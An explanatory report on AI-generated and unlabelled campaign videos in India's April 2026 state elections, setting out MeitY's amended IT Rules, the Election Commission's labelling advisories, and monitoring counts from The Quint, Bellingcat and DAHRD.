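# AI-generated videos in India's 2026 state elections and the rules on labelling them

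## The 2026 state elections and the arrival of AI video

In April 2026, voters in the Indian states of Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal, and in the union territory of Puducherry, elected new legislative assemblies. These were the first state elections since national rules on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February. The rules required online platforms to label realistic synthetic video with a visible or audible notice. The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, separately required parties and candidates to mark their own material with words such as "AI-Generated". Many AI campaign videos still went out unlabelled. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* describes 19 of them from the four states. Several came from the official accounts of parties, candidates or office-holders.

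### The calendar, the parties and the results

The Election Commission announced the schedule on 15 March. Its Model Code of Conduct, a non-statutory code for parties and candidates, took effect the same day and applied until the elections ended. The Week (2026) reported 174 million electors in 824 constituencies, with about 219,000 polling stations run by nearly 2.5 million officials. Assam, Kerala and Puducherry voted on 9 April and Tamil Nadu on 23 April. West Bengal voted in two phases, with 152 seats on 23 April and the other 142 on 29 April, according to the state broadcaster's *ECI announces poll schedule for Assam, Keralam, Puducherry, Tamil Nadu* (News On AIR, 2026). Officials counted the votes in all five places on 4 May.

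The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Hindu nationalist party, governs India nationally. It was defending Assam under Himanta Biswa Sarma, the chief minister (head of the state government). The Indian National Congress, the main national opposition party, challenged him there under Gaurav Gogoi. In Kerala, Congress led the United Democratic Front against Pinarayi Vijayan's governing Left Democratic Front. Regional parties governed the other two states. Mamata Banerjee's Trinamool Congress (TMC) held West Bengal, where Suvendu Adhikari was the BJP's best-known candidate. M. K. Stalin's Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) held Tamil Nadu and faced its old rival, the AIADMK, and a new party, the Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), which the film star Vijay founded in 2024. N. Rangasamy's All India N.R. Congress governed Puducherry in alliance with the BJP.

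| Place | Voted | Chief minister before the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assam | 9 April | Himanta Biswa Sarma (BJP) | BJP and allies 102 of 126, Congress 19 |
| Kerala | 9 April | Pinarayi Vijayan (Left) | Congress-led front 102 of 140, Left front 35, BJP 3 |
| Puducherry | 9 April | N. Rangasamy (N.R. Congress) | N.R. Congress, BJP and allies 18 of 30, DMK 5 |
| Tamil Nadu | 23 April | M. K. Stalin (DMK) | TVK 108 of 234, DMK 59, AIADMK 47 |
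| West Bengal | 23 and 29 April | Mamata Banerjee (TMC) | BJP 207 of 293, TMC 80 |

The figures come from *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026), written for the fact-checking organisation BOOM the day after the count, when one West Bengal seat still had no valid poll. Sarma and Rangasamy kept their posts. The other three governments lost power, and Banerjee and Stalin also lost their own seats. *India's 2026 State Elections* (Sen, 2026) attributes the TMC's defeat to anger over corruption, law and order and a stagnant economy, to the Election Commission's revision of the voter rolls, and to the BJP's success in uniting Hindu voters, and does not include AI among the causes.

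Many official texts from 2026 use the name "Keralam" for Kerala. The national cabinet approved the new name in February (PMIndia, *Cabinet approves alteration of the name of the State of “Kerala*), and the Election Commission was already using it during the campaign. The change became law only on 25 August (The News Minute, *Kerala is now officially ‘Keralam’ as Union govt notifies name change*), so the state was still legally Kerala when it voted. The Election Commission of India's results page, *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026), used the old name.

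### What generated video changed for a campaign

A generative system produces a clip in minutes from a written prompt or a few photographs, whereas a conventional campaign film takes a studio, a crew, some of the politician's time and days of editing. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a speaker to read any script aloud in that person's voice, and a second tool can redraw the lips in existing footage to match. If the campaign translates the script first, the politician appears to speak a language he or she never learnt. This matters a great deal in India, where one party may campaign in Assamese, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil in the same month.

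Before 2026, campaign firms were already using ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude to produce speeches, videos and personal messages in local dialects, according to Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*. The firms also put chatbots on WhatsApp and Telegram to answer voters' questions. Some of these chatbots kept sending messages during the silence period, the 48 hours before the close of voting in which Indian law restricts campaigning.

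Most of the available cost figures are from 2024 and cover voices and avatars. Reported prices then were tens of thousands of rupees for a cloned voice and 100,000 to 200,000 rupees (very roughly $1,200 to $2,400) for an avatar connected to a messaging service. Outlook India repeats an estimate that AI voice calls cost about an eighth as much as a call centre. It also reports that voters received more than 50 million calls in the cloned voices of political leaders in the two months before the 2024 general election. These figures help explain why parties adopted the technology, but they do not include the price of a 30-second video, which had probably fallen a long way by 2026.

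Video generators also remove a forger's need for real footage to cut, slow down or put under a false caption. The older tricks continued, though. Rizwan describes a video that purported to show security forces beating people in West Bengal. BOOM traced it to Bangladesh's February election, partly from a Bengali-script number plate on one of the vehicles. In Tamil Nadu, someone mocked up a cover of the magazine *Frontline* predicting a "Vijay wave". Neither fake depended on generated video, and a rule about AI labels would not obviously have applied to the first one.

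### Deepfakes and provenance data

A deepfake is synthetic audio or video of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. One early example from the Assam campaign imitated a bulletin from the Hindi news channel Aaj Tak. An anchor with a familiar face and voice appeared to report that a leaked intelligence assessment contained a "red alert" for the BJP. According to Outlook India, Aaj Tak never broadcast such a report.

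Many AI campaign videos are not deepfakes. The BJP's Assam unit posted an AI-generated reel about the Charaideo Maidam, the burial mounds of the Ahom kings, which became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2024. The reel credits the BJP government with the listing, an ordinary kind of political boast. The Quint lists the reel as unlabelled but groups it with videos that did not appear to spread misinformation.

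Labels are meant for viewers, who normally don't see provenance data, the information embedded in a file that records where it came from. Google's image generators, for example, add a faint signal called SynthID to their pictures, which a Google tool can later detect. During the campaign, two pictures of Modi circulated as supposed behind-the-scenes shots. One showed him posing with women workers in front of a large camera crew. The other, from Kerala, showed him sitting under a tree in a mundu, the local wraparound garment, holding coconuts. Rizwan reports that SynthID identified both as AI-created or AI-edited. The Kerala picture also had a visible watermark from Gemini, Google's AI model, but people still shared it as a real photograph.

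### The 2024 general election and Bihar

Indian parties first used these tools widely in the general election of April to June 2024, and the best-remembered results were speeches by dead politicians. The magazine New Lines describes a digital M. Karunanidhi, the former DMK leader who died in 2018, appearing at several events in Tamil Nadu. AI also recreated his rival J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. In West Bengal, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI video of its former chief minister Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, then 80 and too ill to appear in public, asking people to "save the country and the state". All three fit the definition of a deepfake, although the last came from the man's own party and presumably misled few people about his health. Parties also hired technicians to build bots that could talk to voters about policy, and the BJP used an AI tool called Bhashini to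 translate speeches.

Fewer deceptive deepfakes appeared in 2024 than many people had expected. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) says that two fact-checking organisations, BOOM and AltNews, reported that synthetic media made up no significant share of the false claims they debunked during the election. Waghre, a technology policy researcher, thinks this was because the tools were not yet good enough and the parties lacked the capacity to use them widely, not because the parties showed restraint. In February 2024, an open letter from 15 organisations and more than 200 people had asked the parties to promise publicly not to make deceptive synthetic media, and none did. Consistent with Waghre's explanation, the BJP's official account published supposedly leaked audio clips that implicated a rival politician in a scam on the eve of the last day of voting in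 Maharashtra's state election that November. Fact-checkers' analyses suggested that at least three of the clips were AI-generated.

Waghre also uses four names for synthetic political content, and they are handy because they separate realism from hostility:

- darkfakes are realistic and negative
- glowfakes are realistic and positive
- foefakes are unrealistic and negative
- fanfakes are unrealistic and positive

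The false Aaj Tak bulletin was a darkfake. An AI video of Modi dancing was closer to a fanfake. Modi called that video a "delight" in May 2024, but police in Kolkata threatened the people who shared a similar one of Banerjee.

The fact-checker BOOM published 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, and 219 of them (20.5%) involved AI, more than double the share in 2024. Outlook India reports that over 100 of the false claims BOOM debunked came from state elections, including 77 from Bihar, which elected its assembly late that year. One manipulated video made the actor Manoj Bajpayee appear to endorse the Rashtriya Janata Dal, an opposition party in Bihar. Fact-checkers choose material that is already spreading and looks doubtful, so these counts do not measure what fraction of all campaign video was synthetic. Still, selection alone cannot easily explain why the AI share more than doubled within a year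 at the same organisation.

Waghre found that official BJP accounts, especially those of its Assam and Delhi units, repeatedly posted synthetic material in 2025 that demonised Muslims and Congress leaders. Other parties used synthetic material to target Modi, in one case depicting his late mother criticising him. Waghre considered the BJP's material more divisive, and wrote in January 2026 that the coming state elections were "particularly worrisome".

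### The range of uses in 2026

The typical AI video in Assam was a short party reel. Besides the one about the burial mounds, the BJP's state unit posted a reel titled "70 Years of Neglect", in which Gogoi and Rahul Gandhi, the national Congress leader, laugh and then run away from a crowd. Congress's Assam unit used AI visuals against Sarma's government on its Instagram account. In February, the BJP posted and then deleted the clip that drew the most anger, a video of Sarma shooting at pictures of Muslim men.

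In Tamil Nadu, Vijay's TVK projected him as a hologram at rallies in several constituencies at once, according to the newsletter The Observation Post. The hologram may have been a plain recording rather than generative AI. The DMK offered voters a chatbot, tnmanifesto.ai, trained on its policy documents, and gave its local organisers tools that wrote campaign material in the local Tamil dialect. Tamil Nadu also had a video that recreated a dead politician, the DMK's founder C. N. Annadurai, who died in 1969. According to The Observation Post, the video was DMK publicity, but in other accounts he asked for votes for the TVK, which Vijay founded in 2024.

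In Puducherry, a humanoid robot called Nila campaigned from door to door, according to The Observation Post, which took the story from the trade publication Storyboard18.

In Kerala, the BJP, Congress and the Left all used AI videos before the vote on 9 April, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Used to Manipulate Voters in Kerala Elections* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so it is decent evidence that all three used AI videos but poor evidence that they manipulated anyone. Some of the videos were plainly jokes, including a set of clips in which Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu competed in the state's election.

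The West Bengal examples are harder to dismiss as jokes because they mixed invention with news. After the Election Commission announced that it would send about 240,000 members of the central police forces to the state, videos of security convoys circulated with the claim that the TMC was "scared". Two Instagram accounts spliced convoy footage with an AI-manipulated shot of Banerjee telling an official that the situation was getting out of hand. The Quint notes that the deployment itself was real.

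## What the labelling rules required, and of whom

Two authorities wrote the rules for these videos. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) regulates companies that offer AI tools or carry other people's posts, and the Election Commission directs parties, candidates and their campaign staff. An AI video on a party's own Instagram account therefore came under both sets of rules, while the same video on an anonymous fan page came under only the ministry's. The authorities also used different tests for which videos needed a label, and neither set a fine for leaving it off.

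### The legal footing of each layer

The ministry's rules are based on the Information Technology Act of 2000. Section 79 of the Act protects an intermediary, meaning a service that carries or hosts other people's content, from liability for what its users post. A company keeps this protection, known as safe harbour, only if it exercises due diligence. The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules of 2021, or IT Rules, set out what due diligence involves. They cover far more than social media. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* lists telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, payment sites and online marketplaces among the intermediaries.

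MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) extended the IT Rules to cover synthetic content. MeitY notified the amendment on 10 February, and it took effect on 20 February. It is legally binding on companies because the government made it under a power in the Act. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected the names of criminal statutes in the English text and did not change the labelling provisions.

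The ministry also answered frequently asked questions about the amendment on 11 February, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026). The answers, available in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, carry a notice that they are not a legal document and do not change the rules. They are the best source of examples, but a court would rely on the gazette text.

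The Commission's labelling requirements rest on Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections. No statute on AI in campaigns supports them. The Commission issued them in letters and advisories, the most detailed of which explicitly cited Article 324, as Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reports. The Supreme Court has long read Article 324 broadly where Parliament has left a gap, so a party cannot treat such a letter as mere advice. But Article 324 does not set penalties for ignoring the Commission's directions.

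### Synthetically generated information

The ministry's amendment applies to "synthetically generated information" (SGI), which must meet three conditions. It must be audio, an image or video, so a chatbot's written answer is not SGI. Someone must have created or altered it "artificially or algorithmically" with a computer. It must also appear real and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

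The realism condition excludes a good deal of campaign material. An obvious cartoon of a chief minister is not SGI, however much AI was used to make it. The condition about computers excludes much less, because it does not mention AI. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* points out that the definition is technology-neutral, so a forger working by hand in ordinary editing software can also produce SGI. Genuine footage with a false caption is not SGI, because the footage is unaltered.

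MeitY's rules have three exemptions. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, if it does not materially change the meaning of the original. The second covers documents, slides, training materials and research outputs with illustrative or hypothetical content, unless the result is a false document or record. The third covers computer tools that only improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability. The ministry's examples of exempt work include cropping, blurring faces and number plates, and adding subtitles.

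Campaigns might most like to use the translation exemption. Subtitles clearly qualify, but a dub in the politician's cloned voice probably does not, because the exemption covers only tools that work "without generating, altering, or manipulating any material part" of the original, and MeitY gives voice cloning as an example of SGI.

Some SGI needs a label and some is forbidden outright. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* calls the two classes "permitted" and "prohibited". The prohibited class includes anything that breaks an existing law, and the amendment names four groups in particular:

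- child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and obscene or privacy-invading content
- false documents and false electronic records
- material about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive

The last group matters most in an election. It covers a person's identity, voice, conduct and statements, whether or not the person took part. The ministry's examples are deepfakes of people making statements they never made, and fake recordings of riots, attacks or election violence.

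On a plain reading, labelling such a video does not make it permissible, because the labelling duty applies only to SGI outside the prohibited class. But the prohibition depends on whether a video is likely to deceive, and a large notice reading "AI-generated" makes deception less likely, so an honest label might move a video of a real politician into the permitted class. Neither the gazette text nor the ministry's answers settle the point. The ministry gives an AI image of a person at an event that never happened as an example of SGI, but does not specify which class it belongs to.

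### One video, from prompt to feed

Suppose a party worker uses an online generator to make a 30-second clip of lifelike but invented fishermen praising a candidate, then posts it on a large social network. Suppose also that the clip misrepresents no real person and is permitted SGI.

Rule 3(3) places the first set of duties on the company that runs the generator. The company must use reasonable technical measures to stop people making prohibited material. It must add a label to permitted clips that viewers can easily notice and understand, or, for audio, a prominent spoken notice at the start. It must also embed permanent metadata or other provenance data, including a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible. The identifier has to show which company's tool made the clip, but not which party ordered it.

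The company may not give users a way to remove or alter these markings. In its answers, the ministry rules out a "remove watermark" button, for example, and an option to export a file without its metadata. But the amendment creates no offence for a campaign worker who crops the label off with another tool. The rules for this stage probably don't apply to a worker who downloads a model and runs it on the party's own computer, because no intermediary is providing the service.

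Rule 4(1A) applies at upload if the network is a "significant social media intermediary", for which the threshold is five million users, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*. Before the clip appears, the network must ask the uploader to declare whether the clip is SGI and then use technical measures to check the answer. If either the declaration or the check confirms that the clip is synthetic, the network must display it with a clear and prominent label. MeitY gives the example of asking "AI-generated: Yes/No" and then checking the file's metadata and other detection signals.

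If the worker truthfully answers yes, the video should get a label. If the worker answers no, labelling depends on the check, and detection tools miss a lot. The rule is unclear about who is at fault when they do. Its explanatory note describes the network's responsibility as taking "reasonable and proportionate technical measures", which suggests that an honest miss is no breach. But the same note extends that responsibility to ensuring that no SGI goes up without a declaration or label, which sounds like a duty to catch every case. Under a separate proviso, a network has failed in due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" offending material. Taken together, the wording seems to treat a network more leniently if it tried to detect the material and missed it than if it knew about the material and did nothing.

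The amendment requires the platform to display the label, while the user only has to say whether the content is AI-generated. The LexisNexis explainer describes the amendment a little loosely as requiring users as well as platforms to label AI content. The amendment sets no penalty for a false answer about a permitted clip, although a platform can suspend accounts for breaking its terms.

Smaller networks do not have to ask for a declaration. They may still have a labelling duty, since rule 3(3) covers services that help people publish or share SGI as well as those that generate it.

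### Removal and the loss of safe harbour

The deadline for acting on a published clip depends on who objects and on what grounds. The network has three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or from an officer whom the government has authorised in writing. A police officer who gives such an order must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general. In the ministry's worked example, a network that receives an order at 11 a.m. to disable a deceptive video has until 2 p.m. to do so. The shorter deadlines apply to all content, not only AI posts, and critics of the amendment regard them as its most dangerous part.

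MeitY had already changed the procedure for these orders in a separate amendment that took effect on 15 November 2025. Digital India, a government site, describes that change as safeguards to make removals transparent, proportionate and accountable.

A network now has two hours, down from 24, to act on a private complaint about impersonation or morphed images, the obvious route for candidates who find deepfakes of themselves. The same deadline applies to complaints about nudity and sexual content. The limit is 36 hours for most other private requests for removal and seven days for general grievances.

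Only the seven-day limit clearly applies to a complaint about the fishermen video, whose only fault would be a missing label. Another clause requires a network that learns of unlabelled SGI to take "expeditious and appropriate action", which can mean removing the clip or suspending the account, but it does not specify a number of hours. The widely reported three-hour rule covers unlawful content, so a harmless video without a label would not normally trigger it.

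Under Rule 7 of the IT Rules, an intermediary that fails in any of these duties loses the safe harbour of section 79, which leaves it open to punishment under other laws. This is a serious threat to a network that ignored a defamatory deepfake, but little threat to one that failed to label the fishermen clip, because that clip breaks no other law for which the network could be liable. The threat would be greater if a court decided that one failure removed a company's protection more widely, but whether it does is unclear from the rules.

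Companies risk less by removing too much than by removing too little. Under the amendment, removing content in compliance with the rules, including with automated tools, does not breach the conditions for safe harbour. A cautious company therefore has good reason to take down a doubtful video when someone objects, but little reason to look for unlabelled videos that nobody has complained about.

### The Election Commission's advisories

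The Election Commission of India introduced its labelling rules in stages. On 6 May 2024, during the general election, it told parties to remove fake content within three hours of learning of it and warned them against using AI tools to make deepfakes. Its letter, *Responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), covered parties' online conduct generally. The Commission also told parties to report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms, and to take persistent problems to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears appeals against platforms' decisions.

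The labelling requirement began on 16 January 2025. The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025) reports that parties had to label any material that AI had generated or significantly altered, using a notation such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content".

The most detailed advisory followed on 24 October 2025, shortly before Bihar voted. The Commission wrote that hyper-realistic synthetic content, including videos of leaders making electorally sensitive statements, was "contaminating" the level playing field, according to Asianet Newsable's *EC advisory to control misuse of AI content*. The advisory kept the three notations from January and added size requirements. A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or video, and in a video it must be at the top of the screen. In audio, it must take up the first 10% of the clip.

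The October advisory also requires the metadata or a caption to name the entity responsible for generating the material. A party could comply by putting the name in the metadata, where ordinary viewers would not see it. Joy reports in *Contaminating level playing field* that parties must also take down misleading AI content within three hours of notice and keep internal records of all their AI-generated campaign material.

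The Commission also told parties not to publish or forward unlawful content that misrepresents someone's identity, appearance or voice without consent and is likely to mislead voters. The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated* quotes the wording. The ministry's prohibition applies whether or not the person consented. A video that clones a party leader's voice with the leader's consent therefore doesn't break this Commission rule, but the ministry's rules might still forbid it.

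The advisory covers "any synthetically generated or AI-altered image, audio, or video" that a campaign uses, whether or not it looks real. A party that posts an AI cartoon of its opponent therefore has to label it, even though the platform does not have to.

The advisory covers national and state-recognised parties, candidates and campaign representatives, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025). It does not cover ordinary supporters or, strictly, unrecognised parties. A party earns recognition through its election results, and the TVK, which won the most seats in Tamil Nadu, had not contested an election before 2026. On a literal reading, the advisory applied to the TVK's candidates and campaign representatives but not to the party itself.

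The Commission had issued the October advisory for all elections until further orders, so it needed no renewal in 2026, but the Commission repeated the main points. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* reports the 10% requirement as part of the guidelines for the Tamil Nadu election. On 19 April, after Assam, Kerala and Puducherry had voted, the Election Commission of India issued a press note, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), which restated the three labels and the duty to disclose the originating entity. The note referred to "political parties", without the word "recognised", and did not mention the 10% figure.

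In the October advisory, the three-hour limit was a deadline for parties to clear their own channels. The April note made it a deadline for social media platforms to act on misleading or unlawful AI content after someone brings it to their notice. This goes further than MeitY's rule, under which the time limit starts only when a court or an authorised officer issues an order.

| | IT Rules after the February 2026 amendment | Election Commission advisory of 24 October 2025 |
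|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Companies that offer AI tools or carry posts, with extra duties for large social networks | Recognised parties, candidates and campaign representatives |
| What content needs a label | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video on any subject, outside the prohibited class | Any synthetic or AI-altered audio, image or video in a campaign |
| Size of label | No figure, but it must be prominent and easy to notice | At least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip |
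| Disclosure of origin | An embedded identifier for the tool, where feasible | The name of the responsible entity, in metadata or a caption |
| Three-hour limit | For platforms, after a court or government order | For parties, after notice of misleading AI content |
| Penalty for a missing label | Possible loss of safe harbour | None specified |

### How the 10% label outlived its source

The Commission's 10% figure almost certainly came from MeitY. The ministry's consultation draft of October 2025, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, would have required a label covering at least 10% of the visual display, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The Commission's advisory uses the same two measurements, and Waghre notes that the two documents came out within three days of each other.

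The ministry warned that generative AI could create "convincing falsehoods" and that people could use them to manipulate elections, damage reputations or commit fraud, according to Telangana Today. It invited comments until 6 November. Respondents included WITNESS (2025), an international human rights organisation that helps people use video to defend their rights.

The final text, published in February, dropped the requirement that the label cover a tenth of the picture. The label now had only to be prominent, "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable". The notification does not explain the change. A fixed percentage is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it would have applied equally to a joke, a film scene and a forged confession. The flexible standard avoids this but leaves room for companies and complainants to disagree about what "prominent" means.

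MeitY also narrowed the definition of SGI. The draft had covered any computer-made or computer-altered "information" that reasonably appeared authentic or true, which could have included text. The final rules added exemptions for routine editing, documents and translation. Khaitan & Co attributes the narrower definition to stakeholders' concerns.

Other changes made the rules stricter. The draft let a company choose between a label and embedded metadata, as long as its choice was visible or audible, but the final text requires a label and, where feasible, metadata too. The final text also added a list of prohibited SGI, applied rule 3(3) to services for publishing and sharing, and cut the deadline for removal orders from 36 hours to three. The shorter deadline became the most disputed part of the amendment, but people who commented on the draft had no reason to discuss it because the draft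 didn't include it.

The Commission did not revise its advisory to match, so in April 2026 a party still had to meet a size requirement that the ministry had considered for platforms and then abandoned. On a vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, a label covering 10% of the screen would fill a full-width band 192 pixels deep. A discreet "AI" tag beside the account name might satisfy the network's duty under the IT Rules, but it would be far too small to meet the party's duty to the Commission.

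The larger label is harder to enforce, however, because the advisory specifies no penalty for leaving it off and no other routine penalty applies. Under its general powers over parties, the Commission can issue a censure or temporarily bar someone from campaigning. It can also suspend or withdraw a party's recognition under the Election Symbols Order of 1968 for defying its lawful directions, but it seems unlikely to do so over an unlabelled reel, since the party could lose its reserved election symbol. The police can prosecute where the content is itself a crime, such as forgery.

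In practice, the Commission relied on the ministry's rules to get content removed. Its April note describes state "IT Nodal Officers", appointed under the Information Technology Act, monitoring and acting on posts during the campaign. The note lists violations of the Model Code, threats to law and order, and false narratives about the polling process as targets, but it does not list missing labels as a separate category.

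### Advertisements and the last 48 hours

Two older controls on campaign material also applied to AI videos, because they cover material regardless of how it was made. One is pre-certification. Before running a political advertisement on television, on radio or as a paid placement online, a party or candidate must submit it to a committee set up by the Commission. In principle, this gives officials a good opportunity to catch an unlabelled AI video before the public sees it.

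Most of the videos in question did not need a certificate before they were posted. *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (August 2024), a set of training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, explains that the Model Code applies to what parties and candidates post online, but that videos on their own accounts do not count as political advertisements. A party could therefore post an AI reel on its own account without having it certified, unless it paid to promote the reel as an advertisement.

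The other control is Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act, 1951, which prohibits displaying election matter in a polling area during the 48-hour silence period before voting ends. Parliament did set a penalty for breaking this rule, of up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The section refers to cinema, television and "other similar apparatus", and the Commission's April note treats print and social media as covered too. Labelling an AI-generated video does not exempt it, because the section restricts election matter whether or not AI produced it.

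The rule applies by polling area, which works better for loudspeakers than for social networks. In West Bengal, silence began on the evening of 21 April in the 152 seats that voted first, while parties in the other 142 could keep campaigning until the evening of 27 April. A video posted on 22 April for voters in the second group could reach voters in the first group within seconds.

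## The monitors' case that unlabelled videos were common and went unpunished

The journalists and campaigners who monitored the 2026 elections argue that parties openly ignored the labelling rules. Parties posted unlabelled AI videos from their official accounts, so it was clear who was responsible. The monitors could spot many of the videos by eye, from over-smooth faces or lips out of time with the words, so Meta and X, which hold the original uploads, could have spotted them too. A label would have taken up only a strip of the screen. Some of the unlabelled videos were vicious, portraying an opposition leader as a Pakistani agent and Muslims as invaders. The monitors conclude that the rules have no practical effect if parties can leave labels off material like this without being punished.

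The monitors' argument depends on whether unlabelled videos were common after 20 February, when the amended IT Rules took effect, and whether anyone was punished for posting them. It doesn't depend on whether any video changed a vote. The Quint's fact-checkers searched for unlabelled videos in four states. The main counts come from *How India’s Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech*, by Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public online material, and from DAHRD, an advocacy group in the Netherlands. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, described the BJP's videos in West Bengal. Together, these sources leave no doubt that parties posted AI videos without labels, but they are much weaker evidence of how common this was.

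### Unlabelled videos on official accounts

The Quint's fact-checking team, WebQoof, searched social media using various keywords and found 19 AI-generated items that had circulated between January and April. Neither the platforms nor the people who posted the items had labelled any of them. The team sorted them into attacks on leaders and parties, propaganda, voter outreach, and miscellaneous items, including memes.

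The outreach videos are the monitors' best evidence among the 19. The BJP, Congress and the DMK used their official accounts to post AI films about their manifestos and welfare schemes. The Election Commission's advisory covers any synthetic campaign material, however innocent, and applies directly to recognised parties. Nobody can argue about who posted these videos, whether they were satire, or whether they looked real enough to count. The Quint calls the missing labels a "direct violation" of the Commission's guidelines, which seems right for party posts made during the campaign.

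Other videos came from accounts whose owners are harder to identify. Two Instagram pages, assam.stories and just.assam.vibes, attacked the Congress leader Gaurav Gogoi and suggested that he was anti-Hindu. Some of their clips showed him in a skullcap. Another page showed Rahul Gandhi on the phone in an aircraft, supposedly leaving "to conspire against India". A video of a dance-off between Chief Minister Himanta Biswa Sarma and Akhil Gogoi, who leads a small Assamese party, was harmless and presumably deceived no one.

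These findings don't give a compliance rate, because the team searched for AI videos without labels and did not count those with them. The 19 unlabelled videos could be most of the AI videos in circulation or a tiny fraction. A keyword search also misses any video whose caption lacks the keywords.

The dates are also a problem, because the search period began about seven weeks before the amendment took effect. The best-known item, a video of Sarma shooting at pictures of Muslim men, predates the new rules. The BJP's Assam unit posted it on 7 February, according to the picture credits in a repost of the Bellingcat article. The clip of Gandhi in the aircraft appeared after the Commission announced the election dates on 15 March, when the new rules were in force. The Quint gives no dates for most of the others.

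### One month of posts from four party branches

Unlike The Quint, Bellingcat collected all the photos and videos that four party branches posted on their official Facebook, Instagram and X accounts in December 2025. It left out posts with no overt political message, such as holiday greetings, and counted each item once even if a party had shared it on all three platforms. It then checked the remaining 1,050 posts by hand for obvious signs of AI, such as unnaturally smooth textures or several people with the same face.

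| Party branch | Political posts | Obvious AI | Share with AI | AI posts with a label | AI posts judged hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BJP, Assam | 202 | 28 | 13.9% | 0 | 24 |
| Congress, Assam | 194 | 41 | 21.1% | 5 | 0 |
| BJP, West Bengal | 297 | 14 | 4.7% | 0 | 7 |
| Trinamool Congress, West Bengal | 357 | 15 | 4.2% | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 1,050 | 98 | 9.3% | 5 | 31 |

Across the four party branches, 95% of the AI posts had no label. Congress in Assam used AI the most of the four and was the only branch to label any of it, labelling five of its 41 AI posts. AI use seems to have depended more on the state than on the party. About 17% of posts from the two Assam branches contained obvious AI, against about 4% from the two in West Bengal, where the BJP and the TMC used it at almost the same rate.

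Bellingcat acknowledges that a check by eye misses subtler uses of AI, so the true shares of AI posts were probably higher. The share of AI posts with labels was probably even lower than 5%, because Bellingcat is unlikely to have missed many labelled posts but could easily have mistaken realistic unlabelled videos for ordinary footage.

But December 2025 was more than two months before the amendment took effect and about three months before the Model Code did. Although the Commission had issued its labelling advisory by then, neither state had an election under way. The five labels in 98 are therefore a baseline for how often parties labelled AI material before platforms had a legal duty to do it for them, not a rate of lawbreaking. A second count of the same accounts in April would have shown whether the rules changed anything, but nobody seems to have published one.

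### The Assam count and one Instagram account

The largest figures in the debate come from the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD). On 7 April, two days before Assam voted, it released a 72-page report, *AI-Weaponised Disinformation, Systematic Exclusion, and Institutional Failure in India's 2026 Assam Assembly Election*. The Federal's *Assam election saw industrial-scale AI disinformation campaign* (2026) quotes the report's central claim, that Assam's election saw the "first industrialised AI disinformation operation in an Indian state election".

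DAHRD monitored 273 accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X. According to The Observer Post's *Industrial-Scale AI Disinformation Targets Assam Muslims Ahead of Polls, DAHRD Warns* (2026), DAHRD's analysts studied 2,462 posts from November 2025 to April 2026. They scored the posts against a rubric of 13 signals and classed 432 of them, or 17.5%, as "very likely" or "likely" to be AI-generated. Counterview's *Report on AI-weaponised disinformation and institutional failure in the 2026 Assam election* (2026) calls these 432 AI posts "confirmed", which is stronger than DAHRD's wording. Press accounts give no error rate for the rubric and do not separate the "very likely" posts from the "likely" ones.

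The 432 posts drew 45.4 million views, a figure in nearly every headline about the report. Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief* reports that most of those views went to one Instagram account, Politooons.

| | AI posts | Views | Average views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 432 | 45.4 million | about 105,000 |
| Politooons | 102 | 40.2 million | about 394,000 |
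| All accounts except Politooons | 330 | 5.2 million | about 16,000 |

Without Politooons, the average falls by about 85%. The 45 million views mainly show that one account was very popular, and they are a poor measure of the reach of the other 330 posts.

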